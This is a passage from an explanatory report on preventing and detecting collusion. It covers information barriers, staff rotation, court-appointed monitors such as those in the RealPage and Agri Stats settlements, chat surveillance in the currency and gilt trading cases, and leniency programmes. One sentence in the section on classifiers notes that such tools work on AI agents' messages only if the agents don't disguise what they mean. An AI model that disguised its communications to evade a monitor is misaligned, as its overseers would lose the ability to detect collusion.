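If A does not know what B has found, the government can keep A honest without paying it anything when B also has evidence. Suppose A asks the company for $10 million. The company agrees only if B has found nothing, when A could get the same amount by reporting. If A asks for $4 million, the company always agrees, but A gives up an average reward of $5 million. A has no reason to believe the company if it says B already has evidence, because the company would say so whether or not it was true.

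The government loses this saving if officials at the two agencies share information, so it also needs a barrier between them. But when the officials are honest, two agencies that each know half the facts may set worse prices than one agency that knows them all. Governments also rarely pay agencies for each piece of evidence, so the example is more useful for explaining why splitting information makes bribery harder than for deciding how to pay officials.

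State-chartered banks in the US provide evidence on what a second regulator adds, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining them on a schedule set by law. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi compared the ratings that the two gave the same bank and found that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often. A bank with a lenient state supervisor therefore still faced a stricter federal one.

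The study found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient out of self-interest, such as hopes of a job at a bank. Their leniency seemed to come from giving more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, from having fewer resources. A second regulator can therefore be useful even where nobody is colluding, and a difference in strictness between regulators does not prove collusion.

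### Rotating officials

In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), Klaus Abbink tested whether staff rotation reduces bribery. People played a bribery game in a laboratory, either with the same partner throughout or with a new one each round. Those who changed partners paid smaller bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. Someone who bribes a stranger cannot count on a favour in return, since the two may never deal with each other again.

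Studies outside the laboratory support rotation less directly. In *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (2017), Coviello and Gagliarducci compared Italian towns where the mayor narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor narrowly lost. Longer tenure led to fewer bidders and higher prices in public contracts. Collusion between officials and favoured local firms could explain this, but so could long-serving mayors becoming less careful.

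Rotation can also improve what officials report. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, 2010) studied a bank that regularly reassigned its loan officers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, they reported more bad news about it, and their reports were more accurate. They probably expected a successor to discover anything they left out. An organisation that wants this benefit should let new officials read their predecessors' files.

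The drawback of rotating officials is that new ones know less about the industry and may have to rely on the company to explain it. An agency can reduce this problem by rotating only the people who make decisions and keeping its technical staff in place. It should also fix the rotation dates in advance, so that a company cannot use its influence to have a strict official moved early.

### The US intelligence barrier before 2001

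People may apply a barrier much more widely than its rules require. In the 1990s, the US Justice Department limited contact between FBI agents gathering foreign intelligence and people working on criminal cases. Judges approved intelligence surveillance under different conditions from criminal surveillance, and the department wanted to stop prosecutors from using intelligence surveillance to get around the criminal rules.

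The Justice Department's written procedures of July 1995 allowed considerable sharing and explained how intelligence agents should tell prosecutors about evidence of a crime. But the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 2001, concluded in its 2004 report that officials misunderstood and misapplied the procedures almost immediately. A department office became the gatekeeper for information going to prosecutors, although the procedures did not give it that role. FBI agents came to believe, wrongly, that they could not share anything from intelligence surveillance with criminal investigators. Later, some believed they could not share any intelligence with them, whatever its source.

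In late August 2001, the FBI began looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future September 11 hijackers. An agent investigating the bombing of the warship USS Cole asked to join the search, but an FBI analyst told him that the barrier did not allow it. According to the commission, the agent could have taken part because al-Mihdhar had a possible connection to the Cole bombing and the National Security Agency had approved passing its information to the agent. Nobody knows whether the agent would have found al-Mihdhar in time.

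The agents had reason to be cautious, because sharing too much information could anger the court that approved surveillance and damage their careers. They faced no comparable penalty for sharing too little. Other organisations that punish only leaks can expect their staff to be overcautious too.

One remedy is to record refusals to share information, as a bank's control room records crossings of its information barrier. Anyone who refuses would have to cite the rule that forbids sharing, and someone outside both groups would check whether it does. The check would have to be quick, since the agent on the Cole case asked to join the search less than two weeks before the September 11 attacks.

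## Choosing and empowering a third-party monitor

An outside monitor needs enough access to notice a breach and good reasons to report it. Both depend on who selects and pays the monitor, what it may see, whom it reports to, how long it serves and who checks its work. The US settlement with RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, covers most of these choices in detail and is a useful model.

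### Who selects the monitor

The Justice Department selects RealPage's monitor, and the court approves the choice. RealPage may suggest three candidates, but the department need not choose any of them, and RealPage cannot oppose the appointment. *Final Judgment* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains almost the same rules for Agri Stats, the company that shared data among meat processors.

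These rules stop a company from choosing someone lenient, but officials can also choose badly. In 2007, the federal prosecutor Chris Christie picked John Ashcroft, a former attorney general he had served under, to monitor the medical device maker Zimmer. Zimmer expected to pay between $28 million and $52 million. After widespread criticism, the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2008 to have a committee consider candidates and to get senior approval. In the RealPage case, court approval offers a similar safeguard if the judge asks how the department found its candidate.

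The Department of Justice's settlement notice, *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), calls the monitor a "monitoring trustee". The European Commission uses this term for someone who checks that merging companies keep the promises they made to win approval. Under the Commission's model texts, the company proposes a trustee and the Commission accepts or rejects the proposal. The Commission names a trustee itself only if it also rejects the company's later proposals.

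A company may know better than an official which experts understand its business. But professional trustees depend on companies to keep proposing them, and companies may avoid trustees known to be strict. The Commission can counter this by refusing trustees who have done poor work before.

The European Commission has less freedom to impose a monitor than a US court does. In 2004, it ordered Microsoft to accept and pay for a trustee with wide powers of investigation. An EU court annulled that part of the decision in 2007 because the Commission had no authority to give such powers to an outsider or to make Microsoft pay. EU trustees therefore usually work under commitments that the company has offered.

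### Who pays

RealPage pays its monitor but has little control over the fee. The Justice Department approves the terms, and if the two sides can't agree on a contract within 14 days of the appointment, the department may ask the court to set them. Paying late violates the judgment. If RealPage disputes a bill in time, it must put the money in escrow until the dispute ends. The monitor can also hire consultants at RealPage's expense, but must report their rates within three business days.

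A company can pay for its own monitor without buying influence, provided that it can't reduce the fee or end the contract. But a monitor who charges by the hour still has an incentive to find more work. The Agri Stats judgment addresses this by requiring regular reports of the hours worked, the tasks done and the rates charged, and by letting Agri Stats take a dispute over costs to court.

### What the monitor may see

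RealPage's monitor may inspect the software's code and pseudocode, a plain-language outline of what the code does. The monitor may also obtain documents showing how RealPage trains its models, how the software sets prices and whether it uses landlords' private data. RealPage must give the monitor full access to current and former staff, records and premises, subject to legal privileges and reasonable protection for trade secrets. Once a year, RealPage must tell all its employees that they can speak to the monitor without reprisal.

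A monitor can learn from the code what the software can do, but not always which data it used on a given day. To test whether the software uses competitors' private rents, the monitor could record the rent it recommends for one building, change those private rents in a copy of the database, and run the software again. The recommendation should not change, apart from the settlement's narrow exceptions. The judgment doesn't list such a test, but it allows the monitor to take any steps that the monitor and the Justice Department consider necessary.

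Agri Stats sells reports, so its monitor reviews those reports, the data behind them, and the prices and terms offered to customers. The monitor also receives the names of potential buyers outside the meat industry, so it can ask a restaurant chain, for instance, whether Agri Stats really tried to sell it a report.

The Justice Department carries out the first review of Agri Stats' revised reports, contracts and compliance programme, and the monitor isn't supposed to repeat it. This saves money, but if the department overlooks a flaw, the monitor may take the flawed version as its baseline. The monitor still has the power to review them again and should probably do so for a few randomly chosen reports.

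Some monitors have a much wider task. In a 2023 settlement with poultry processors accused of sharing information on workers' pay, the Justice Department required a monitor to examine the companies' compliance with federal antitrust law across their entire poultry businesses. A company that shared wage data might also share prices, and a monitor with a narrow mandate could miss that breach. However, a wider mandate costs more and leaves the monitor less attention for each part of the business.

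### To whom the monitor reports

RealPage's monitor sends the Justice Department a written report every year, with the first due six months after the department approves the monitor's work plan. The monitor may also speak to the court *ex parte*, meaning without RealPage or the department present, when it considers this reasonably necessary. It could do so, for example, if RealPage stopped paying it or the department ignored its warnings. But RealPage can't answer an accusation it doesn't know about, so a judge should let the company respond before acting on one.

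The monitor provisions in the Agri Stats judgment, as filed in May 2026, do not mention private contact with the court. But the monitor reports to the six states that joined the case as well as to the Justice Department, so a federal official who wanted to overlook a breach could not easily hide it. RealPage's monitor reports only to the federal government. North Carolina was still pursuing its own case against RealPage after the federal settlement, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The state would presumably have wanted to read the monitor's reports.

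The public can't normally read the monitor's reports, because the RealPage judgment bars the monitor and the Justice Department from disclosing them outside the federal executive branch, except in legal proceedings or where the law requires it. Confidentiality protects RealPage's trade secrets and may encourage staff to speak openly, but it also prevents tenants and researchers from judging whether the monitor does a good job.

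### How long the monitor serves

RealPage's monitor serves for three years, and the Justice Department can add up to 18 months. The judgment itself lasts seven years unless the department ends it early, so it may have no full-time outside monitor for at least its last two years or so. Agri Stats' monitor serves for seven of that judgment's ten years. After three years, the department can end the monitor's term, depending partly on how well Agri Stats has complied and cooperated.

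| | RealPage | Agri Stats | EU merger trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Justice Department, with court approval | Justice Department, with court approval | Company proposes, Commission approves |
| Payment | Company | Company | Company |
| Main material | Code, training records, pricing records | Reports, data, customer terms | Whatever shows that the company is keeping its commitments |
| Reports go to | Justice Department, and the court if necessary | Justice Department and six states | Commission |
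| Frequency | Yearly | At least yearly | Usually monthly while a required sale is pending |
| Term | 3 years, plus up to 18 months | 7 years, with a review after 3 | Until the Commission releases the trustee |

A monitor with a long term has time to understand complicated software, but it may also grow close to the people it watches. Replacing part of its team halfway through the term can reduce that risk, as rotating officials does.

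The company shouldn't decide whether to renew the monitor's term, because a monitor that wants to stay would then have a reason to please it. The RealPage judgment leaves the decision to extend the term to the Justice Department. This arrangement can still distort the monitor's work, since the monitor may earn another 18 months of fees if it reports that problems remain.

### Internal compliance officers

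Because an outside monitor can't attend every meeting, the RealPage judgment also requires the company to appoint an antitrust compliance officer, whom the Justice Department must approve. The officer attends RealPage's meetings with landlords or sends someone with antitrust training. If anyone brings up a forbidden subject, the officer must send the department and the monitor a list of the participants, a description of the discussion, and any documents, recordings and chats within 30 days. The officer carries out "bi-annual" audits, presumably twice a year, to check several software features and whether data borrowed for new buildings has been removed.

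RealPage's general counsel must certify the company's compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The staff who advise landlords on prices must swear that they have not passed on other owners' private data. Such statements are a weak safeguard by themselves, as Bird's false certificates in Idaho showed. They are more reliable when the people making them expect to be checked, and the monitor can check them by interviewing the advisers and their customers.

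The compliance officer still works for the company and may hesitate to report a senior colleague. Requiring outside approval for the appointment helps only at the start. A designer could also require the monitor's consent before the company dismisses the officer or cuts their pay.

An internal officer may be enough for some companies. The Justice Department requires the landlord Willow Bridge to appoint an officer to audit its compliance every year, but requires an outside monitor only if Willow Bridge uses another company's pricing software without a suitable certification. This limits the cost of a monitor to the case where the risk of coordination is greatest, because software from a common supplier could link Willow Bridge's rents to those of its rivals.

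### Why a monitor might keep quiet

Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent, such as a factory owner, a foreman and a worker. Output depends on the worker's effort and on how easy the job is. The worker knows how easy it is, but the owner sees only the output. The foreman sometimes finds proof of how easy the job is, which he can hide but can't forge.

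When the owner doesn't know that a job is easy, the worker can put in little effort and still meet a target meant for a hard job. Suppose the effort he saves is worth $100 to him. If the foreman finds proof that the job is easy, the worker will pay him up to $100 to hide it. The owner can't tell a foreman who hid the proof from one who never found any, so punishing every foreman who reports no proof would punish honest ones too.

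The owner can instead pay the foreman at least $100 for the proof, so that the worker cannot outbid him. He can also lower the target for hard jobs, which reduces what the worker gains by pretending a job is hard, but then the factory produces less when a job really is hard. Tirole showed that the owner does at least as well with a contract that leaves no room for a bribe as with one that allows bribes. Preventing the bribe still reduces the owner's profit, so a supervisor who might collude is worth less to him than an honest one.

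The model assumes that the foreman and the worker keep their secret bargain. In practice, neither could enforce it in court, so real bribery is riskier than in the model. But a company can offer a bribe without cash by hinting at consulting work after the monitor's term, and a monitor who expects years of further business with the company has reason to trust the hint. The US judgments require monitors to certify that they have no conflicts of interest. The certificate should also rule out working for the company for several years after the term ends.

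### The price of silence

Suppose a breach is worth $1 million to a company, and the monitor finds it. If the monitor keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that someone checks and discovers this, which would cost it $4 million in fines and future fees. Its expected loss from staying silent is therefore $0.4 million, so any bribe between $0.4 million and $1 million leaves both the company and the monitor better off. To prevent such a bribe, the designer has to eliminate the $0.6 million difference between these amounts.

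In general, if *G* is the company's gain from the breach, *L* the monitor's loss if caught, *p* the chance of getting caught and *r* a reward for reporting the breach, a bribe can't work as long as

*r* + *pL* ≥ *G*.

A reward of $0.6 million makes the monitor indifferent between reporting and staying silent, because silence then costs it $1 million. Without a reward, raising the chance of getting caught to 25% has the same effect, since a quarter of $4 million is $1 million. In practice, the designer should set the reward or the chance of getting caught somewhat higher, so that the monitor prefers to report.

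The 25% is the chance that someone checks a report and finds what the monitor left out. If checks miss half of what monitors hide, someone has to check every second report. How often checks are needed depends just as much on how much the monitor can lose. A small consulting firm with only $1 million at stake would need to be certain of getting caught.

Penalizing the company also helps. If RealPage, for example, had to pay $2 million when a check exposed the bribe, a 10% chance of a check would reduce the most it would offer from $1 million to $0.8 million. The gap would shrink to $0.4 million, and raising the chance of a check to about 17% would close it without any reward.

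If a check costs $100,000, raising the chance of checking each report from 10% to 25% adds an average of $15,000 per report. Paying a $600,000 reward for each report that reveals a breach costs an average of $30,000 per report if one report in twenty does so, and almost nothing if the prospect of a report deters breaches altogether.

The formula makes rewards look safer than they are, because Tirole's foreman couldn't forge evidence. A real monitor may be able to present an innocent error as a serious breach, or threaten to do so unless the company pays. Rewards suit breaches that leave clear proof, such as a file that contains a rival's current rents when it shouldn't, but checks are safer for matters of judgement.

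### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested several of these ideas together in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

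The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then repeated the measurements at some of these factories, without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

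Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% did according to independent measurements. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented or adjusted them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report wrongly that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the new rules improved their reports too. The old system's incentives had therefore made these auditors less honest, and had not just attracted dishonest people.

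The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. This result matters more for anyone designing a barrier, because honest reports are of little use if the monitored company does not change its behavior.

Since the new system changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much each mattered. A designer who copies only the central payment may get a much smaller effect. Compliance with an information barrier is also harder to measure twice than smoke, so the monitor should keep the code, data and interview notes it relied on to let a second reviewer check a random sample of its conclusions. Random assignment may be hardest to copy, because few people both understand pricing software well and have never worked for a company in the industry.

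The value of a check also depends on whether a penalty follows. In a related experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers had Gujarat's regulator inspect some factories about twice as often, with the extra visits chosen at random. Compliance improved only slightly, because the regulator mostly reserved its expensive penalties for extreme polluters, which its officials were already good at finding. In the bribery example, raising *p* to 25% works only if the monitor actually loses the $4 million.

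### Who checks the monitor

Neither US judgment requires anyone to repeat a random sample of the monitor's work. The Justice Department could still do so, because it keeps its own right to inspect RealPage's code, obtain training documents and interview employees. It could choose one or two findings from each annual report and have an engineer who has never met the monitor redo the work behind them. The monitor should know this will happen, but not which findings the engineer will check.

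If the department decides that a monitor is not diligent or costs too much, it can ask the court for a replacement. RealPage can object to the monitor's actions only for malfeasance, meaning serious misconduct, and not because it disagrees about the scope of the monitor's task. It must object in writing within 20 days. Restricting objections in this way prevents a company from overwhelming a monitor with complaints, but it also makes RealPage depend heavily on the department to restrain a monitor who goes too far.

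The Agri Stats settlement also lets the Justice Department and the states ask the court for further measures if the monitor hasn't secured compliance or Agri Stats hasn't cooperated. They can't use this power unless they notice the failure, which is another reason to check the monitor's reports against evidence that the monitor didn't collect.

### How monitors have performed

The monitors for RealPage and Agri Stats have barely started, and the record of earlier monitors consists mostly of individual disputes. After a judge found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices, she appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich as its monitor in 2013. Apple objected to his $1,100 hourly rate and his bill of about $138,000 for the first two weeks, and claimed that he was exceeding his mandate. Bromwich complained that Apple was obstructing him. An appeals court let him continue, and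 his term ended in 2015 after the Justice Department concluded that Apple had put a meaningful compliance programme in place. That is encouraging, but it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from Bromwich rather than the judgment itself.

Complaints about cost have influenced policy. In May 2025, the Justice Department's criminal division told its prosecutors to appoint a monitor only where the benefits outweigh the cost, and to cap hourly rates and approve a budget. Those rules don't cover civil cases such as RealPage, but anyone designing a civil monitorship could easily adopt them. A cap on rates is safer than a tight cap on total hours, because a company could use up the monitor's hours by answering questions slowly.

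Leniency is harder to observe, since a lenient monitor and its client both have reason to keep quiet. In 2014, New York's financial regulator concluded that the accounting firm PwC had softened a report on a Japanese bank's dealings with countries under US sanctions, after pressure from the bank. PwC paid $25 million to settle. The bank had hired PwC itself, so the case, like the Gujarat experiment, supports having someone other than the monitored company choose and pay the monitor. It is little evidence of how often court-appointed monitors are lenient.

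A monitor can also do its job and still leave the main problem in place if the rules it checks are too narrow. In 2020, after accusing the concert company Live Nation of repeatedly breaking its 2010 settlement over Ticketmaster, the Justice Department had the court add a monitor and extend the settlement. In 2024, the department sued to break the company up. The new case covered much more than the old settlement, so it doesn't prove that the monitor failed.

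Better evidence would be difficult to collect. Courts tend to impose monitors on companies with serious problems, so comparing these with other companies would make monitors look less effective than they are. Most monitors' reports also stay confidential. *Corporate Crime* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures of whether its agreements with companies accused of crimes were working. Many of those agreements involved monitors. A designer can avoid this problem without revealing trade secrets by publishing a short yearly summary of how many checks the monitor made, how many breaches it found, how quickly the company corrected them and how much the monitoring cost.

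## Recording and reading the parties' messages

A monitor with full access to a company's files learns little if the company never recorded its staff's conversations with rivals. Banks record more of these conversations than most businesses, partly because financial regulators require it. Much of the evidence on this kind of monitoring therefore comes from trading floors.

### The currency chat rooms

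In November 2014 the FCA, which regulates how UK financial firms behave, fined five banks a total of £1.1 billion for failing to control their currency traders. It later fined Barclays £284 million. Between 2008 and 2013, traders at rival banks told each other about their clients' orders, often using code names for the clients. Their groups had names like "the 3 musketeers" and "the A-team". They also revealed their banks' spreads, according to Orrick's *Financial Conduct Authority Announces Fines Against Banks For Foreign Exchange Practices* (2014). A spread is the gap between the prices at which a bank buys and sells a currency, so it is part of what customers pay.

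The orders were valuable because of the "fix", a daily reference rate at which many clients agree to trade. One widely used fix was based on trades made from 30 seconds before 4 pm to 30 seconds after. Suppose clients ask a bank to sell them €200 million at the fix. If the bank buys the euros for an average of $1.3000 each and the fix is $1.3010, it makes $200,000. A trader might try to push the rate up by buying heavily during that minute, but he would probably fail if a rival was selling just as heavily. If the rival tells him about its orders beforehand, the two can avoid trading against each other.

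The banks had many of these conversations on file, but the FCA found that their monitoring was not designed to identify such behaviour. The practice became public in June 2013, when Bloomberg News reported it, citing dealers who knew about it. Regulators then demanded the banks' messages. UBS had failed to investigate a whistleblower's report from 2010, according to Lincoln Daily News (2014).

Banks began to restrict chat rooms before the fines. IBTimes UK reported that UBS had followed Citi and Barclays in banning rooms shared by dealers from several banks, though senior staff could approve exceptions. UBS also told employees never to use personal devices for its business. That rule supports the ban, because a bank can't record conversations on a phone it doesn't control.

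### Chats between government-bond traders

Traders in UK government bonds, called gilts, had similar conversations in the same years. In February 2025 the CMA, the UK's competition authority, fined four banks a total of £104.46 million for them. A fifth, Deutsche Bank, paid nothing because it had reported its own conduct. Each exchange took place in a private Bloomberg chat room between one trader at each of two banks:

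| Banks | Days with unlawful exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank and Royal Bank of Canada | 41 | November 2009 to April 2013 |
| Deutsche Bank and Citi | 12 | July 2012 to January 2013 |
| Deutsche Bank and HSBC | 12 | October 2009 to June 2010 |
| Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley | 8 | October 2009 to June 2011 |
| Citi and Morgan Stanley | 3 | December 2011 to February 2012 |

A ban on rooms shared by several banks would have missed all of these.

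*UK government bonds* (2025), the CMA's decision on Deutsche Bank and Royal Bank of Canada, reproduces the traders' messages. On 8 December 2009, the Deutsche Bank trader wrote that his mid-price for a certain gilt was about 99.97. A mid-price is the midpoint between a trader's buying and selling prices. Eleven minutes later the other trader replied "91 mid", presumably meaning 99.91. Each then had a good idea of what his rival would quote to the next customer. The CMA concluded that the purpose of such exchanges was to restrict competition, but made no finding on whether they affected prices.

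The case also suggests that a bank may need to keep its records for more than five years. The timetable in the CMA's *Anti-competitive arrangements in UK government bonds* dates the start of the investigation to November 2018, more than five years after the last exchange, so a bank that deleted messages after five years would have had none of the relevant ones left.

### From capture to escalation

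A firm that wants to monitor messages first lists every channel its staff may use for business, including voice calls. It keeps a copy of everything sent or said on them, with names and times, where staff can't alter or delete it. It then forbids business on all other channels. If customers insist on an app the firm has banned, the firm should try to offer a recorded version, or staff will be tempted to ignore the ban.

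The firm cannot read every message, so it has to select some for review. The cheapest method is a word list, which flags phrases such as "keep this between us" or "call my mobile". It would not flag "91 mid", which looks like any other message about prices. A search for clients' real names would also miss messages that use code names.

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely a message is to be improper. It can take context into account, such as whether a price went to a customer or a competitor. Few firms have many confirmed examples of their own, but the CMA's decision would be a good source because it marks the unlawful disclosures in bold and includes the innocent messages around them. An operator can use similar tools on AI agents' messages, as long as the agents don't disguise what they mean.

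Reading a random sample of messages finds very little collusion. If 10 messages in a million are collusive, someone who reads 10,000 chosen at random has about a 10% chance of seeing one. A small sample is still worth reading because staff can't avoid being sampled by choosing their words carefully.

Firms can also choose which messages to read by who is talking to whom. *Christopher Ashton v FCA* quotes the FCA's finding that chats between currency traders at different banks were common practice, so contact with a rival was not suspicious in itself. A long-running private chat room is more unusual. The Deutsche Bank trader shared one with a trader at Royal Bank of Canada from October 2009, and its title combined their nicknames with the words "are back". A manager who received a yearly list of such rooms could have asked what this one was for.

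The reviewer has to understand the business, because someone who doesn't know which prices are public can't distinguish a leak from market gossip. Even the CMA's investigators asked the Deutsche Bank trader in interviews what his messages meant, and he confirmed that one of his figures was an internal price. The reviewer should also check what the traders did next, since a suspicious message is stronger evidence if their prices or bids look suspicious too.

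A reviewer who finds a likely breach should take it to a lawyer or compliance officer who does not report to the trading desk. That person has to secure the records and decide quickly whether to tell the authorities, because full immunity usually goes only to the first firm that reports. The firm should record why it closes an alert or dismisses a complaint, so that someone else can check for warnings the firm should have taken seriously, like the one UBS received in 2010.

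### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a firm's staff send 1 million messages, of which 10 are collusive. A tool catches 90% of the collusive messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. This happens even though the tool rarely misclassifies a message, because there are about 100,000 innocent messages for every collusive one.

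If each alert takes five minutes to review, the whole batch takes about 84 hours. A bank that sends a million messages a day would need around 12 full-time reviewers. After closing a hundred false alerts in a row, a reviewer may not read the next one carefully.

A stricter setting, which flags fewer messages, can reduce reviewers' workload. If it flags 0.01% of innocent messages and 60% of collusive ones, reviewers receive about 100 false alerts and 6 true ones. The firm now misses four collusive messages instead of one, which may be acceptable when the same people collude repeatedly, because the firm only has to catch them once.

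For example, over the 41 days of exchanges between Deutsche Bank and Royal Bank of Canada, a tool with just a 5% chance of flagging the traders on any one day would have had an 88% chance of flagging them at least once, if the daily results were independent. They probably would not have been independent, since a tool that misses a trader's jargon once is likely to miss it again. Still, firms should count the alerts for each pair of people as well as judging each message separately. Three weak alerts about the same two traders may deserve more attention than a single stronger one.

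A claim that a tool catches 90% of collusive messages is also hard to verify, because nobody knows how many it has missed. A firm can get a rough estimate by planting messages copied from past cases and counting how many the tool flags and how many of those the reviewers escalate.

### Conversations on unrecorded apps

Since 2021, US regulators have penalised many financial firms for failing to keep records of business conversations. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $200 million to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives. In September 2022, the two agencies announced penalties of about $1.8 billion against a group of large banks and brokers. Staff at these firms, including supervisors and senior executives, had discussed business on personal phones, by text message and through apps such as WhatsApp.

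These penalties are strong evidence that business conversations move to unmonitored channels even when a firm forbids it, but much weaker evidence that collusion moves there too. The firms had broken record-keeping rules, and the agencies did not need to prove that anyone had said anything improper. Many employees probably used the apps because their customers did. But a firm that has no record of innocent conversations on these apps will also have no record of any collusive ones.

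Firms can look for signs that conversations are missing from their records. If two traders who used to chat every day suddenly stop but still seem to know each other's plans, they may have moved to another channel. A more direct clue is a message in which one trader asks another to check WhatsApp. A firm can block apps on work phones, but searching employees' own phones is far more intrusive and may require their consent.

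### Screening public statements

Companies can also replace secret conversations with public ones. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas studied US firms after other countries adopted leniency laws, which reduce or cancel penalties for cartel members who confess. In a 2020 summary for the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, the researchers report that the affected firms' prices and profit margins fell, which suggests the laws increased competition. The firms also changed how they discussed customers and prices in public.

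Marx (2019), who discussed the study at a Federal Trade Commission conference, describes two of these changes. The firms talked more about their products in earnings calls, where managers discuss results with investors. They also made fewer requests to keep important sales contracts confidential. Rivals can learn a competitor's prices from a published contract, just as Danish concrete producers learned each other's discounts from official price lists.

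The researchers interpret this as some firms switching from explicit to tacit collusion. That is plausible, but firms facing more competition may also have more to explain to their investors. If firms did switch, the fall in margins suggests that public statements worked less well than private agreements.

Competition authorities can use software to search these statements. Duso and colleagues (2025), cited by Idowu and colleagues, proposed a text screen for signs of collusion in companies' public statements. Azevedo, Harrington and Rusu (2026), in *Collusive Content in Corporate Communications*, used a language model to scan almost 500,000 company transcripts. About 600 of them (0.12%) met the criterion for collusive content.

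Even if none of the companies had colluded, a model that wrongly flagged 0.12% of innocent transcripts would have produced the same number, so the low percentage does not make the 600 transcripts reliable evidence of collusion. More encouragingly, the model was reasonably good at finding episodes that were already documented. An authority would still have to read the 600 transcripts to check whether rivals had responded to one another.

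The European Commission has already acted on this kind of screening. In January 2024 it inspected the world's largest tyre makers without notice, relying partly on their earnings calls. Michelin argued in court that the Commission lacked the sufficiently serious indications of an infringement that it needs before inspecting a company. In July 2025 the EU's General Court upheld most of the inspection decision and accepted that statements in earnings calls can justify an inspection. It annulled the decision for one part of the suspected period because the evidence was too weak.

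The judgment concerned only whether the Commission could look for evidence at Michelin, not whether the tyre makers had colluded. Using a text screen to help justify an inspection is reasonable, because an inspection prompted by a false alert is expensive and disruptive for the company but does not make it pay a fine for something it did not do.

Companies will probably respond by telling investors less, as some critics worry, and investors would lose some useful information. An authority can limit this by explaining that it is most concerned about conditional statements, in which a company says what it would do if its rivals acted similarly.

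### Why insiders still matter

Insiders provided the lead in both chat-room cases. Dealers spoke to journalists about the currency traders, and Deutsche Bank reported the gilt traders to the CMA. Insiders know what the code names mean and what people said on unrecorded channels. They can also tell a reviewer whose messages to read.

Suppose a tip points to one trader who sent 10,000 messages, of which 5 are collusive. The tool from the earlier example now performs much better:

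| | All staff | One trader, after a tip |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Collusive messages | 10 | 5 |
| True alerts, on average | 9 | 4.5 |
| False alerts, on average | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.9% | 31% |

Leniency programmes encourage firms to provide such leads. Idowu and colleagues describe how MAN revealed a cartel of EU truck makers to which it belonged and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other members paid €2.93 billion. Firms that come forward later can still get a discount. Citi applied for leniency during the gilts investigation and had its fine cut by 35%, then by another 20% for settling early. Together, these reductions lowered the fine from about £33 million to £17.16 million.

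A calculation shows how leniency and monitoring work together. Two firms each expect to earn another £20 million from colluding, which they keep even if an authority catches them and fines them £100 million each. Without leniency, a firm that confesses pays the fine for certain, so both stay silent. If the first firm to confess gets immunity, it gives up the £20 million but pays no fine, so confessing is better than staying silent once the chance of a fine exceeds 20%.

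Suppose monitoring alone creates a 10% chance of getting caught, which is too low to make either firm confess. If each firm also sees a 12% chance that the other will confess first, the combined chance of a fine is 1 − 0.9 × 0.88, or about 21%, and each now does better by confessing. Better monitoring can therefore start a race to confess even if it rarely catches anyone directly, because each firm has to consider whether the monitoring has made the other more likely to confess.

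Once a scheme has ended, firms have no future profits to give up, so by the same calculation even a small risk of detection makes confession worthwhile. Leniency may therefore reveal many old schemes but fewer active ones. The gilts exchanges, for example, had ended more than five years before the CMA opened its investigation.

Leniency can also seem unfair. In the gilts case, Deutsche Bank took part in 73 of the 76 days of exchanges (counting each pair of banks separately) and paid no fine. But without its report, the CMA might never have discovered any of the exchanges. An authority can reduce the unfairness by requiring the reporting firm to cooperate fully and by leaving customers free to sue it for their losses.

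An employee may want to report collusion when the firm does not, but usually has more to fear from reporting it. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Protection Directive requires member states to provide safe reporting channels inside and outside organisations and to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The European Commission also runs an encrypted tool for anonymous tips. An outside channel is particularly useful when managers profit from the scheme or, as at UBS, fail to investigate.

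Some US programmes go further and pay whistleblowers a share of the fines collected. Idowu and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can substantially increase the number of high-quality tips. Payment could also attract false accusations, but an accuser earns nothing unless the authority proves its case and collects a fine. A harder problem is that an employee may delay reporting so that the scheme and the likely fine grow. The authority can discourage this by reducing the reward for someone who knew about the collusion long before reporting it.

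### Privacy and cost

Reviewers who read employees' messages to look for collusion may also learn about someone's illness or divorce, or a complaint about a manager. In the example above, they read roughly 1,000 innocent messages to find 9 collusive ones. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an employee whose employer had read his private messages on a work account, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring.

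A firm can reduce the intrusion by telling staff which channels it records and giving them another way to send private messages. It can also monitor only people who handle competitively sensitive information, and hide names from reviewers until an alert looks serious. Staff will probably still write less freely, even about legitimate business, if they know that strangers may read their messages.

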